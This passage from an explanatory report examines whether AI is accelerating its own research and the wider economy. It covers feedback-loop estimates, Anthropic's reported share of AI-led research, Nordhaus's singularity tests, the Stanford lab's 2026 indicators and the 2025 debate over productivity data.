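Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. Suppose φ is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% improvement in AI capability speeds up research by 0.9%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of computing power for experiments cuts the last effect to 0.5%, the total is 0.8 and progress slows unless people add more inputs.

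The product of the effects in brackets would need to reach only 0.2 if φ is 0.8, as for chips, but 3.1 if φ is −2.1, as for the whole economy.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from existing data, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to measure capability. They calculated that AI research would have to become at least 15% more productive with every point on the index. The actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software on their own. At 9%, research productivity doubles after eight points, compared with five at 15%.

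So the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and may overstate the gain for research as a whole, because engineers also have to choose problems and wait for experiments. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calculation as a very loose first draft. They list several bottlenecks that might end an acceleration, including data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

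AI might also improve more at AI research than at other work, because developers can often check quickly whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, whereas it may take years to learn whether a company's strategy was good. Progress could then accelerate inside AI laboratories and have much less effect on the economy.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

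In a system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) from the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two statements are compatible because, by the formula for weak links, research would speed up by only about 35% if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work.

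Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, interprets the same kind of data as showing that AI tools have made research faster, but that the pace is not continuing to increase. The steady pace of Epoch's index since 2024 fits this view. But it doesn't rule out the feedback, because AI's growing contribution may be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A steady pace is also weak evidence about whether progress is self-sustaining, because companies have been buying much more computing power at the same time. To separate the causes, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

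### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI were about to transform the whole economy, there should be signs of it in ordinary economic statistics. Nordhaus designed tests to look for these signs in American data, and defined the Singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. The table shows the results from his 2017 version.

| What he measured | What should happen before a Singularity | Result |
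|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | It is above 1 | Unclear, because it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | It rises | Failed, because it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Share of income that goes to capital | It rises towards 100% | Passed, with a rise of almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | It rises faster and faster | Failed, because it had fallen slowly since 1960 |
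| Share of computers, software and similar assets in all capital | It rises towards 100% | Passed, but only slowly |
| Productivity in industries that use information technology | It speeds up, revealing gains that official figures miss | Failed, because there was no broad rise |

The last test checks a claim by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics overlook an explosion of productivity from Silicon Valley. If businesses were getting much better computers and software than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them should show faster productivity growth.

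The 2015 draft also tested for rapidly falling prices of capital goods and accelerating wages, according to a summary in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*. Capital prices outside computing were falling relatively slowly, and wage growth was slowing. In the published article, Nordhaus (2021) kept the six tests in the table and tentatively concluded that the Singularity was not near.

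Nordhaus also estimated how far away the Singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. He extended the recent trend and found that the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. By the other test that the economy passed, the Singularity was more than a century away.

These dates are less informative than the tests, because he predicted an acceleration by extending a straight line. In his own simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it explodes, so an economy on that path could fail the productivity test until quite late. One participant in the forum discussion also objected that the tests rely on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

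### The 2026 update

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues Nordhaus's tests with twelve indicators. Its 1 July 2026 edition found "no decisive evidence of transformation". The lab kept three of the tests, on productivity, capital's share of income, and information capital, but dropped those on the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity gains because both are hard to measure regularly.

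It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In the equation Y = A·K, the ratio is 1/A, so it falls as machines become more productive. But it might rise early on if companies build many machines before automation has much effect on output.

For each indicator, the researchers fitted a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulated later values as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and compared them with the actual values. An indicator counts as strong evidence if its recent average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, and as mild evidence if it is between the 80th and the 95th.

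| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; output per hour; energy use; two measures of how far capital has replaced labour along supply chains |

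Six of the twelve indicators are in the top fifth of the simulations, when chance alone would put two or three there. But three of the six measure the growing importance of computers and software, so they are not independent. Because the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, an old trend that continues also counts as evidence. Both strong indicators are continuing old trends, so they don't show that anything has sped up recently.

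The two supply-chain measures test the loop most directly. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital instead of labour, including at all its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines make the product, and the machines that make it, without human work. The share is flat or slightly falling for electronics, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

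The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its ratings every month, and some have changed. An undated edition rated real interest rates neutral, while the July edition counts them as mild evidence. Interest rates should rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. They can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

### The dispute over productivity in 2025

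Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, had been more optimistic in February, when Fortune (2026) reported his argument that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible. Statisticians had cut their estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing, which implied more output per worker. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation, but allowed that the benefits might take time to appear.

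CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation for higher output per hour. Firms may have kept more workers than they needed after the pandemic disrupted the labour market, and then gradually reduced the surplus. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output growth hardly changed. If firms were replacing people with machines, capital input would probably have grown faster than before, but its growth also slowed.

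Spending by the largest technology firms shows what investors expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest American firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and may invest about twice as much in 2026. They calculate that investment on the scale projected through 2027 corresponds to a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. But investors can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telephone companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable, and several went bankrupt even though Internet traffic kept growing.
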